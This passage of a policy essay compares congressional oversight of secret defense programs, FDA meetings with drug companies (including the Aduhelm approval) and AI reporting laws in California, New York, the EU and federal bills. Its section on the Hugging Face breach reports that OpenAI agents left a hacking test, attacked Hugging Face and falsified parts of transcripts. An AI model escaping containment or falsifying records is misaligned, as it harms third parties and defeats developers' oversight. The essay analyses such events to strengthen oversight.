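Congress had already given itself a right to information about programs like the A-12. Section 119 of Title 10, which it first enacted in December 1987, a month before the Navy signed the development contract, requires the Defense Secretary to report on special access programs to the defense committees. These are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber, along with the Appropriations subcommittees on defense. As amended, the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* sets four main duties:

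- By March 1 each year, the Secretary reports the total budget request for these programs and gives each one's description, milestones, past costs and estimated future costs.
- By February 1 each year, the Secretary lists and justifies new special access programs, with their estimated cost and any similar programs that already exist.
- The Secretary ordinarily gives 14 days' notice before changing a program's classification or making classified information about it public.
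- The department may not start a program until it has notified the committees and 30 days have passed.

The Secretary can, case by case, leave particular information out of the first three kinds of report if including it would harm national security. The information then goes only to the chair and top minority member of each committee and subcommittee, at most 12 people in Congress. This exception does not cover the 30-day notice. A parallel section of the U.S. Code lets the administrator of the government's nuclear weapons agency waive the notice and waiting period, but the administrator must then inform the committee leaders.

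Waived programs therefore put a heavy burden on a dozen busy people. The statute does not specify whether those leaders may share the details with an aide or a technical expert, and a member who doubts a cost estimate may have few people to ask.

In 2021 Congress added some protection against officials who withhold more than this. *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, a section of the U.S. Code that sets similar rules for another group of secret defense programs, now forbids the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs, including special access programs. But Congress left the older waiver in place and did not explain how the two provisions interact.

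These rules might not have prevented Congress's mistake about the A-12, because the Secretary supplies the estimates and in April 1990 believed the wrong ones. Section 119 does not require the department to tell the committees when its own analysts disagree.

Section 119 also covers only Defense Department programs, so it gives the committees no right to hear about a developer's unreleased AI model, however secret the company keeps it. If the department put its testing of such models into a special access program, the committees would be entitled to learn about the testing and its cost, but not necessarily how the models performed.

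### Where AI companies resemble weapons programs

Legislators depend on AI developers for information much as officials depended on Livermore and the A-12's contractors. In each case, the people who know the technology best also want its development to continue. Even GAO largely had to compare one group of Livermore scientists' accounts with another's. The House members who watched Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 relied on the company to choose the target.

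Disagreement can stay inside an AI company as easily as it stayed inside Livermore. The company's executives decide who briefs Congress, just as Batzel decided who spoke for the laboratory. An engineer who thinks the briefing is too optimistic may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and whistleblower law determines how safely that engineer can speak up.

Bad news can also fail to reach the people who testify, as happened with the early warning signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. An executive who doesn't understand the problem can mislead legislators without meaning to, as Cheney did.

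The comparison fails on money and access because the government was the customer for both weapons and had extensive rights to information about them. Auditors worked at the A-12 plants, the Navy received monthly cost reports, and officials could reduce payments or cancel the contract. GAO read seven years of Livermore's files. When Christle finally got permission to look, the evidence was already in a Pentagon office. An official who doubts a developer's account of its own unreleased model usually has no such records to consult, and GAO has no general right to search a private company's records.

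Woodruff could not even tell reporters which statements he disputed without revealing classified information. Dissenters at AI companies have one advantage over him, because most of what they know is not classified. They can be fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but that is less serious than disclosing nuclear secrets.

AI models are also much easier to test. Each major experiment on the X-ray laser required an underground nuclear explosion, and the A-12 never flew. Testers can run the same trial on a model a thousand times, and customers can try the model too once the company releases it. An exaggerated claim about a released model is therefore unlikely to last for years, as Teller's did, though one about an unreleased model could last much longer.

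Public financial reports may help less than they did with the A-12. Anthropic has had to file them since it went public in November 2026, and a large loss on a product would probably appear in them. A model that ignores its instructions in testing might not cost the company anything that quarter. A committee would be more likely to learn about that by asking the developer which of its researchers disagree with the briefing and inviting one of them to speak, much as the six members of Congress asked for Kidder.

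## Drug companies' private meetings with the FDA

No company can market a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although the FDA doesn't buy the drugs it reviews, unlike the Navy, which buys aircraft. FDA staff hold many private meetings with drug companies each year, often long before a company applies for approval. These early meetings resemble an AI developer's preview of an unreleased model, because a company tells officials whose decisions will affect its profits about a product the public cannot examine. The FDA has much more detailed rules for its meetings than Congress has for AI briefings.

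### From the request to the minutes

*Formal Meetings Between the FDA and Sponsors or Applicants of PDUFA Products*, guidance that the FDA (2026) issued in August, describes the current procedure. It replaced a 2023 draft, according to RAPS (2026), a society for regulatory professionals. The guidance is mostly advice, but its deadlines come from commitments the agency negotiated with industry under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which makes drug companies help pay for reviews.

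To ask for a meeting, a company sends the FDA a written request with the meeting's purpose, a proposed agenda, the people it plans to bring and the FDA specialists it wants to hear from. The request should also include the company's exact questions, normally no more than ten, and the company can't get around the limit by splitting one question into parts. The FDA can refuse if, for example, the company is asking too early, but it has to give its reasons in writing.

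The company also sends a briefing package that summarizes its results with numbers. In its guidance, the FDA tells companies to report whether they changed a trial's goals or analysis during the trial, because a company that chooses its measure of success after seeing the data can make a failed trial look successful. The FDA also warns that merely calling a result "significant" doesn't give reviewers enough information.

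There are six types of meeting, each with its own timetable:

| Type | Typical purpose | When the FDA needs the package | When the meeting should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Restart a stalled program or deal with an important safety issue | With the request | Within 30 days of the request |
| B | Prepare for the first human trials or for an application | 30 days before the meeting | Within 60 days |
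| B (end of phase) | Plan the large final trials, known as phase 3 | 50 days before | Within 70 days |
| C | Discuss anything else about development or review | Usually 47 days before | Within 75 days |
| D | Settle one or two narrow issues | With the request | Within 50 days |
| INTERACT | Get early advice on an unusual product before human testing | With the request | Within 75 days |

FDA staff discuss the package among themselves and agree on preliminary written answers. They send these to the company at least five days before most meetings, or two days before Type A and ordinary Type B meetings. If the answers are clear enough, the company can ask to cancel the meeting, and the written answers then become the official record. For some meeting types, the FDA may decide from the start to reply only in writing.

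An FDA employee chairs the meeting. Presentations are usually unnecessary because everyone should have read the package, and if the company brings a lot of new material, FDA staff may decline to comment on it. A live demonstration like the one Anthropic gave House members would be out of place. At the end, someone, usually from the company, summarizes what the two sides agreed, and FDA staff can correct the summary.

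The FDA does not allow anyone to record the discussion. Instead, it sends the company official minutes within 30 days, listing agreements, disagreements and things still to do. A company that disputes the minutes can object in writing. The FDA may leave the minutes as they are or issue an addendum, which also notes any objections the company still has. The minutes are a weaker record than a transcript, but this process ensures that both sides learn within weeks if they remember the meeting differently.

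### What the public sees afterward

While the FDA reviews a drug, it typically treats even the existence of the application as confidential commercial information, according to CSPI's *The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA*. Federal law also forbids agency employees to reveal trade secrets they learn through their work, but it does not authorize them to withhold that information from Congress or from committees with jurisdiction.

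After approving a new drug, the FDA publishes much of its file as an "action package", with trade secrets and other confidential commercial details removed. Booz Allen Hamilton's *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2006), which the agency commissioned, found that a typical package contains the FDA's decision letters, its scientists' reviews, correspondence and meeting notes. Some packages also include minutes of meetings held before the company applied for approval. Researchers can therefore learn, a few years later, what officials warned a company about.

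A drug that never won approval had no such package, so the company's meetings with the FDA about it usually stayed secret. The public could therefore learn more about drugs the FDA approved than about those it rejected, even though patients had taken some of the rejected drugs in trials.

### Whether early meetings help

Companies that meet the FDA early do better on average. Booz Allen Hamilton examined 77 applications for new drugs submitted from fiscal 2002 to 2004. Companies that had met the agency before the final phase of human testing won approval in the first round of review 52 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for companies that had not, according to FDAnews' *Study*. Meetings held just before the application seemed to help less. Almost half of the companies that had one won first-round approval, close to the 47 percent rate for all applicants. Booz Allen suggested that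 these later meetings had focused on formatting the application instead of on the results.

The 52 and 29 percent are hard to interpret because the consultants had too few cases for a statistical analysis and companies chose whether to ask for a meeting. Large American companies won first-round approval about twice as often as small biotechnology companies with no previous approvals. Booz Allen Hamilton's larger follow-up, *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance – Final Report* (2008), found that larger, more experienced companies made more use of early meetings.

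Suppose 100 large companies each have a 60 percent chance of first-round approval, 100 small ones each have a 30 percent chance, and meetings have no effect. If 90 of the large companies and 40 of the small ones hold a meeting, about 51 percent of the companies with meetings will win first-round approval, compared with 34 percent of those without. Most of the gap that Booz Allen found could therefore appear even if meetings had no effect.

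The kind of drug matters too. FDA reviewers told Booz Allen that companies sometimes skipped early meetings when patients already had other treatments, and those drugs also got less attention from the agency. A new treatment for a deadly disease might get both more meetings and a quicker approval because everyone wants it.

The 2008 report has somewhat better evidence, from 185 applications. First-round approval went to 40 percent of applications when the FDA identified a major deficiency before the company applied, and to 19 percent when it identified one during the review. All these applications had serious problems, so the comparison doesn't simply set good companies against bad ones. But problems that reviewers notice early may be easier to fix. The report also found many cases where the FDA raised an issue early and the company did not deal with it in time.

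Estimates of the time saved vary widely. Anne Pariser, then an FDA official responsible for rare diseases, compared drugs approved from 2010 to 2012. Average clinical development was more than three years shorter for drugs whose developers had met the agency before human trials began. Among drugs for rare diseases, the difference was six years. The biotechnology trade group BIO (2014) gave a median saving of 1.4 years, or 2.1 for rare diseases. A few programs that lasted decades would raise an average much more than a median, which may explain part of the difference. Pariser's comparison also leaves out drugs that failed, including any whose developers met the agency early and then spent years on them.

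The largest improvement came after the FDA built more communication into every review of a new drug, beginning in October 2012. First-round approvals rose from 54.8 percent of 219 applications to 79.5 percent of 171, according to the FDA's *PDUFA V Program Assessment* (2017). Companies could not opt out, so the increase can't be explained by better-prepared companies choosing to attend. But the same change gave reviewers about two more months for each application, and the agency had also just gained a new way to speed up promising drugs, so nobody can tell from these totals how much the conversations contributed.

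I think early meetings probably help, because a company that learns before its final trial that it plans to measure the wrong thing can still change the trial. But the evidence on how much they help is poor. All of these studies measure speed or approvals, which would also improve if regular contact made reviewers more lenient. To check for this, researchers would need to look at how the drugs performed after approval.

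### Biogen and the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm

Biogen designed Aduhelm to remove amyloid plaque, a buildup of protein in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 the company stopped both of its large final-stage trials after an independent committee reviewed the early results and concluded that the trials would probably miss their main goals.

About two months later, Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed findings from the stopped trials with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that Type C meeting, on June 14, the agency and the company agreed to analyze the data together in a "working group". Only one of the two trials now looked successful, and the FDA described the data in its minutes as "incomplete, complicated, and partially discordant".

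*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) is the fullest account of what followed. It is by the staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, both led by Democrats. The staff investigated for 18 months and reviewed more than 500,000 pages from Biogen and the FDA.

They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between Biogen and the FDA in the year from July 2019. They found no official record of 66 of the calls and email exchanges. The FDA could not give a total because it had no "clear record" of its informal contacts with Biogen. According to one FDA reviewer, Biogen kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency, although FDA guidance makes the agency responsible for the minutes of formal meetings.

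The gaps in the records are not evidence that anyone said anything improper. FDA staff had to document "substantive" calls, but their manual did not define the word. Without records, though, the agency couldn't show that the conversations had been proper, and its critics had no reason to believe it without proof.

FDA statisticians took part in the working group at first. In September 2019 an FDA statistician concluded that the drug had not met the standard of "substantial evidence of effectiveness". From around October, after the statisticians had raised concerns, their colleagues stopped inviting them.

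On November 6, 2020, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts about the drug. The agency and the company normally write separate briefing documents for such a committee. This time they wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. The statisticians first saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due. In October, FDA staff had asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the agency had written for its own response into the company's section, where the advisers would have read it as Biogen's argument.

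None of the 11 outside advisers recommended approval, even though they had read a document that favored the drug. The FDA's own later review found that the document was more favorable than the agency's divided staff were. The advisers did their job, but the FDA did not have to follow their advice.

In April 2021 an internal FDA council also responded unfavorably to ordinary approval of Aduhelm. Within three weeks the agency told Biogen it was considering accelerated approval instead. This route lets the FDA approve a drug for an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, such as reducing plaque, while the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The agency approved Aduhelm on June 7 without asking the outside advisers about this route. Three of them resigned, and one, Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history."

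The approval initially covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, though Biogen had tested the drug only on people in the early stages. Some Biogen staff worried about the lack of evidence for other patients, but an internal document noted that the company had "NO plan to push back" on the broad wording, either internally or with regulators. Biogen was able to keep these doubts to itself despite 115 contacts with the FDA in one year. The FDA narrowed the wording a month after approval.

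### The replies and what happened to the drug

The FDA had already reviewed its own conduct after a complaint from Public Citizen, a consumer group. The review, dated eight days before the approval, concluded that the early contacts with Biogen were appropriate because patients badly needed a treatment. It also found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that a joint briefing document was the wrong choice when FDA staff disagreed. The agency did not publish the review, and the public learned its contents from the House report.

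When the report came out, the FDA told Fortune (2022) that it is "the agency's job to frequently interact with companies". Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions. The FDA also told Good Morning America that it had based the approval on its scientific evaluation of the data and had begun making changes in line with the committees' recommendations. One recommendation was to record all substantive contacts with companies.

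Later trial results partly support the FDA's decision on Aduhelm. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another drug that removes plaque, had slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people. That makes it more plausible that removing plaque can help. But a similar drug from Roche failed in two trials that November, so the FDA could not safely assume that Aduhelm worked just because it removed plaque.

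Biogen had estimated that sales of Aduhelm might reach $18 billion a year and set the price at $56,000 per patient, but it earned only $3 million from the drug in 2021, before it halved the price. Several large hospitals refused to use it, and in April 2022 Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. In January 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so patients may never learn whether it worked. The company said its reasons had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

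Many people saw what happened as regulatory capture, and it may have been, but Dunn's enthusiasm could explain much of it even if he had no wish to please Biogen. He thought one of the trials might be "a home run". A reviewer who has spent a year helping to build the case for a drug will find it hard to judge it objectively, whatever his original motives.

### What companies leave out of their announcements

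When the FDA declines to approve an application, it sends a "complete response letter" explaining why. For years it kept most of these letters secret, so investors and patients relied on whatever the company chose to announce. FDA researchers could compare the letters with the announcements and measure how much companies left out.

Peter Lurie and five colleagues at the FDA compared the agency's letters declining to approve new drugs with the companies' press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), published in the medical journal BMJ. They divided 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013 into 687 statements and found that only 93 of these appeared in the press releases. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and another 13 press releases matched none of the statements in the letter.

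Other FDA researchers have since studied earlier stages of the process. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, looked at cases where the agency considered an application too deficient to review. CSPI describes a study of how often companies announced that they had applied. Together the three studies show how the news affected what companies disclosed:

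| What the company knew | How often it told the public |
|---|---|
| It had applied for approval | 222 of 249 applications (89 percent) |
| The FDA wanted a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 19 of 32 letters (59 percent) |
| The FDA had refused even to review the application | 16 of 103 letters (16 percent) |
| The FDA's specific criticisms in a rejection letter | 93 of 687 statements (14 percent) |
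| More patients had died on the drug than in the comparison group | 1 of 7 letters (14 percent) |
| The FDA's reasons for refusing to review | 35 of 644 reasons (5 percent) |

The 14 percent figure for criticisms somewhat overstates how misleading the companies were, because a minor complaint about manufacturing counts as much as a finding that the drug did not work. A press release also can't reproduce a long letter. But companies did little better on serious matters, reporting 16 percent of the statements about effectiveness and 15 percent of those about safety. Leaving out deaths is the most troubling, even though only seven letters mentioned them, because it is hard to think of a good reason to omit them when announcing a rejection.

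A company could truthfully announce that the FDA had asked for more information and let readers assume that the problem was small. The researchers worked for the FDA, which had an interest in correcting false impressions of why it rejected drugs. Outsiders could not repeat their work because the letters were secret. Doshi (2015), in *The many problems of the research enterprise*, noted that no company in the study had published its actual letter.

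### Publishing the rejection letters

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters. Drug companies objected that the letters contained confidential commercial information and that releasing them without permission would be illegal (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*). The FDA did not adopt the proposal for 15 years.

On July 10, 2025, the FDA posted more than 200 complete response letters and called the release "radical transparency". All of them concerned products that the agency later approved, according to *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025). Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that most had already been public in the approval packages. The new database made the letters easier to find but gave the public little information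 about drugs that had failed.

On September 4 the agency went much further, releasing 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. Wicks and Butler (2025) wrote in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the public had never had access to such letters. The FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. It removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details from the letters but leaves in the company's name.

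A company that plays down an FDA rejection must now expect investors to read the rejection letter soon. That should make company announcements more complete, and anyone can check this by repeating Lurie's comparison on the newer letters. Publishing the letters also weakens the argument that confidentiality requires keeping a whole document secret, since the FDA found that it could black out the sensitive parts.

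### What AI briefings could borrow

The briefing package is the easiest part of these meetings to copy. A committee could ask a developer to send its test results a few weeks before a demonstration, including the number of attempts, the failures, and any changes it made to the test or scoring after seeing results. With such a package, members who watched Mythos break into a simulated bank would have known whether the run was typical.

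Setting the questions in advance would help too. At an FDA meeting, the company asks most of the questions because it wants advice. At an AI briefing, the legislators need the information, so they should write the questions, get the developer's written answers before the meeting, and use the meeting to discuss the answers that don't satisfy them. The committee's staff could then write the minutes and attach any objections from the developer.

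Congress would find it harder to copy the FDA's expert reviewers. The FDA employs physicians, chemists and statisticians whose job is to review trial data, while a congressional committee may have one or two aides who understand AI testing. The committee could borrow specialists from a government laboratory. Having experts is not enough, though. In the Aduhelm case, FDA statisticians saw the problem, but their colleagues stopped inviting them to meetings. A committee that borrows several experts should hear from each of them directly, especially any who disagree with the rest.

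Congress would not gain the FDA's power to refuse approval by changing how it holds meetings. A drug company answers awkward questions because it cannot sell the drug until the agency is satisfied, and the law sets the standard of evidence it must meet. A legislator at an AI briefing usually has no application to decide and no agreed standard for a good enough result, and the developer can release the model whatever the members think of it. Unless Congress adopts some form of licensing, a committee that wants a proper briefing package has to rely on the company's goodwill or on a chair willing to issue a subpoena.

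The committee could still follow the FDA's practice of opening its files on a drug after approving it. Before the briefing, the committee and the developer could agree to publish the minutes and written answers on the day the model goes on sale, with trade secrets and details useful to attackers removed. Customers and outside researchers could then compare what the company told legislators with the model itself.

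## Laws that require confidential reports from AI developers

Developers give private briefings voluntarily and decide what to show legislators. A law can instead require them to report on a schedule to a named official, with a penalty for lying. California has had such a law since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union has its own version. Under most of these rules, though, developers report to an agency, and legislators get a limited summary or nothing.

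In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that "neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight" into what developers' models can do, and asked for mandatory independent audits. Existing laws give officials more insight than the letter suggests, but they give lawmakers much less than they give officials.

### California's reports on internal use

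California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the law requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report before offering a new frontier model to others, and report critical safety incidents. They must also send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

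The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the main part of SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are the closest thing in the law to a private briefing. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing.

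Covering internal use is valuable because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can buy it, as happened in July 2026, when an internal prototype led the attack on Hugging Face. But the company both assesses the risk and writes the summary, so it will have little to report if it doesn't look hard for risks. The law reduces this problem somewhat by requiring the company to explain in its published framework how it assesses internal-use risk, and by penalizing it for departing from that framework.

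The summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records act, according to a digest of the law posted on Plural Policy. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

Legislators have slightly more access to incident reports than to the internal-use summaries. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the attorney general or the office may, but doesn't have to, share an incident report with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. This permission does not cover the summaries. The office's annual report to the Legislature, due from January 1, 2027, must contain anonymized, combined information about the safety incidents the office has reviewed, but nothing about the summaries. A legislator could therefore learn how many incidents occurred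 without learning which companies had them, or what danger any company saw in its unreleased models.

No one outside the company has to check a summary before the office receives it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. Proving that a summary was false would require internal records, so the state depends heavily on employees to report it.

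### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* found that the New York and California laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

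Under New York's RAISE Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will run two reporting channels. One is for safety incidents, and the other is modeled on California's confidential channel for internal-use summaries. The original act would have let the attorney general read developers' unredacted safety plans. In the final version, the new office receives developers' reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

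New York's office may be in a stronger position to review reports because it can write rules, perhaps including rules on what a useful summary must contain. It will also hear about incidents sooner, since developers have 72 hours to report one, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten this to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, citing the governor's announcement, reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

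The office will start publishing annual reports in 2028, according to an online encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators and the public will be able to read them, but developers will send their summaries to the office.

### Reports to the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher.

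Most of the detail on reporting under the EU's AI Act is in a code of practice from July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and, normally by the time it puts a model on the European market, a report on the model's test results and risks, including the company's reasons for considering those risks acceptable.

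Unlike California's emergency office, the AI Office can verify what developers report. It can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Penalizing incomplete answers matters because a developer can mislead officials with a selection of true facts.

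The reports are confidential, and signatories publish summaries only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. Neither the act nor the code provides for sending the reports to the European Parliament. The act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market, so a developer that uses a powerful model only internally may never have to write a report about it. California's law covers internal use, but the state has no means of checking the reports it receives.

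### What the federal bills would tell Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced on July 23 and developed with Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive internal-use summaries every three months. A developer would need the Under Secretary's agreement to follow a different schedule, whereas in California it only has to notify the office.

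Congress would not receive the summaries. From 2028 the Under Secretary would send it an annual report on safety incidents, again anonymized and combined. State attorneys general could opt in to receive both the summaries and the incident reports, which the chair of a congressional committee would have to request or subpoena.

Under the bill, a developer that, for security reasons, gives a model only to partners bound by confidentiality could delay publishing its transparency report if it sent the report to the Under Secretary first. This rule seems to fit Anthropic's early handling of Mythos, which it held back from general release. Officials would have had a written account of the model by the time partners got it, but House members could still have relied on a demonstration.

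Legislators would learn much more in an emergency. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and within three days would have to send the order, the reasons and any technical assessment to Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and the two Judiciary committees. These documents would be unclassified as far as possible, with a classified annex if necessary, which would help members see which parts they could repeat. The list of recipients does not include the intelligence committees or the House Homeland Security Committee, which watched Mythos in May.

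The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable. This should push officials to issue written orders that Congress sees instead of making private requests, as they did in 2026. However, a company could still agree to a private request, and officials could cite a different reason for a restriction.

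The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu introduced the same day, is narrower. It would require large developers to be able to shut their models down and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could subpoena documents and take sworn testimony, and it would report to Congress only after ordering a company to act. The bill does not provide for a classified annex or outside evaluators.

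| Law or bill | What developers send confidentially | Who reads it | Who can check it | Largest fine | What legislators get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody routinely | $1 million per violation | Annual incident totals, and single incident reports if officials choose |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar summaries and incident reports | Financial Services office | The same office, through its rules | $3 million for repeat violations | A public annual report from 2028 |
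| EU AI Act and code | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | AI Office | AI Office and its experts | 3 percent of revenue or €15 million | Nothing automatic |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Commerce, and attorneys general who opt in | Licensed evaluators, for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Annual incident totals, and emergency orders within three days |
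| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incident reports | Homeland Security | Homeland Security, by subpoena | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | A report after each emergency order |

Two newer proposals appeared in the weeks before the new Congress. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on November 19 and a draft text on December 2, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes a proposal with mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model. The proposal would let states adopt stronger rules. The announcement does not mention reports to Congress, classified annexes or protection for employees.

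On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act, which a release on Targeted News Service describes as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had argued for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. He wanted the law to require monitors at every company, including those that had not volunteered. For legislators, the important detail is whether a monitor may answer a committee's questions directly or only through an agency.

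### How the rules fit the Hugging Face breach

Existing state law might not have required OpenAI to report the breach as a safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state definitions depend on actual harm, such as death or injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it hurts someone, and OpenAI's agents hurt nobody. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That clause may have applied, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. But OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed nearly every element of it.

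The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report any loss of control within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, four days before its agents attacked Hugging Face. If it had recognized a loss of control that day, its report would have been due on July 8, in time for officials to ask why testing was resuming. But the leaders handling the incident had not recognized the warning signs, so the 72-hour period might not have started.

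The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". This is probably because the text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that lawmakers were treating the breach as a reason for more regulation. They would need to change the exclusion for the bill to clearly cover such a breach.

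Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would let the Under Secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. Developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and officials would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it.

### Outside evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization." The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The organization would get unredacted records and access to staff, and would report at least every six months.

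Several details make this stronger than the auditing promises companies made to the White House in the fall. The evaluator would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The lead evaluator would have to certify that the report omitted no material information. Within 30 days the company would publish a redacted copy, and federal or state law officers could challenge excessive redactions. Members of Congress could then compare the published report with what the company told them in private.

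The company would still choose the evaluator, and presumably pay for the work. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, and GAO would report each year to two committees on whether the evaluators were independent. Evaluators would also be immune from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. That may persuade more organizations to take on the work, but it removes one reason to be careful, so their care would have to depend mostly on the threat of losing a license.

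The bill would forbid a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in the transparency report it publishes with a model, but it does not apply this rule to the confidential internal-use summaries. The rule would cover some misleading omissions that the ordinary false-statement law, Section 1001, does not. A deliberate lie in a summary would still be a crime under Section 1001, but an accurate but badly one-sided summary would be harder to punish.

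The bill would also displace state reporting rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the bill's targets. California legislators could lose even their annual incident report, although the state's attorney general could opt in to the federal incident reports.

### Employees who inform Congress

Employees are often best placed to know that a company's confidential report is wrong. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower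 laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

Reporting laws partly fix this, because a company that hides an incident or lies in a summary is now breaking the law, and an employee who exposes it can use existing protections. The laws don't help an employee who thinks an accurate report describes an unacceptable risk.

SB 53 goes further. *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of the bill by the California Legislature, describes "enhanced whistleblower protections" for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the list does not include the state Legislature. A congressional committee might count as a federal authority,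 but an employee who reported to one would risk a court deciding otherwise.

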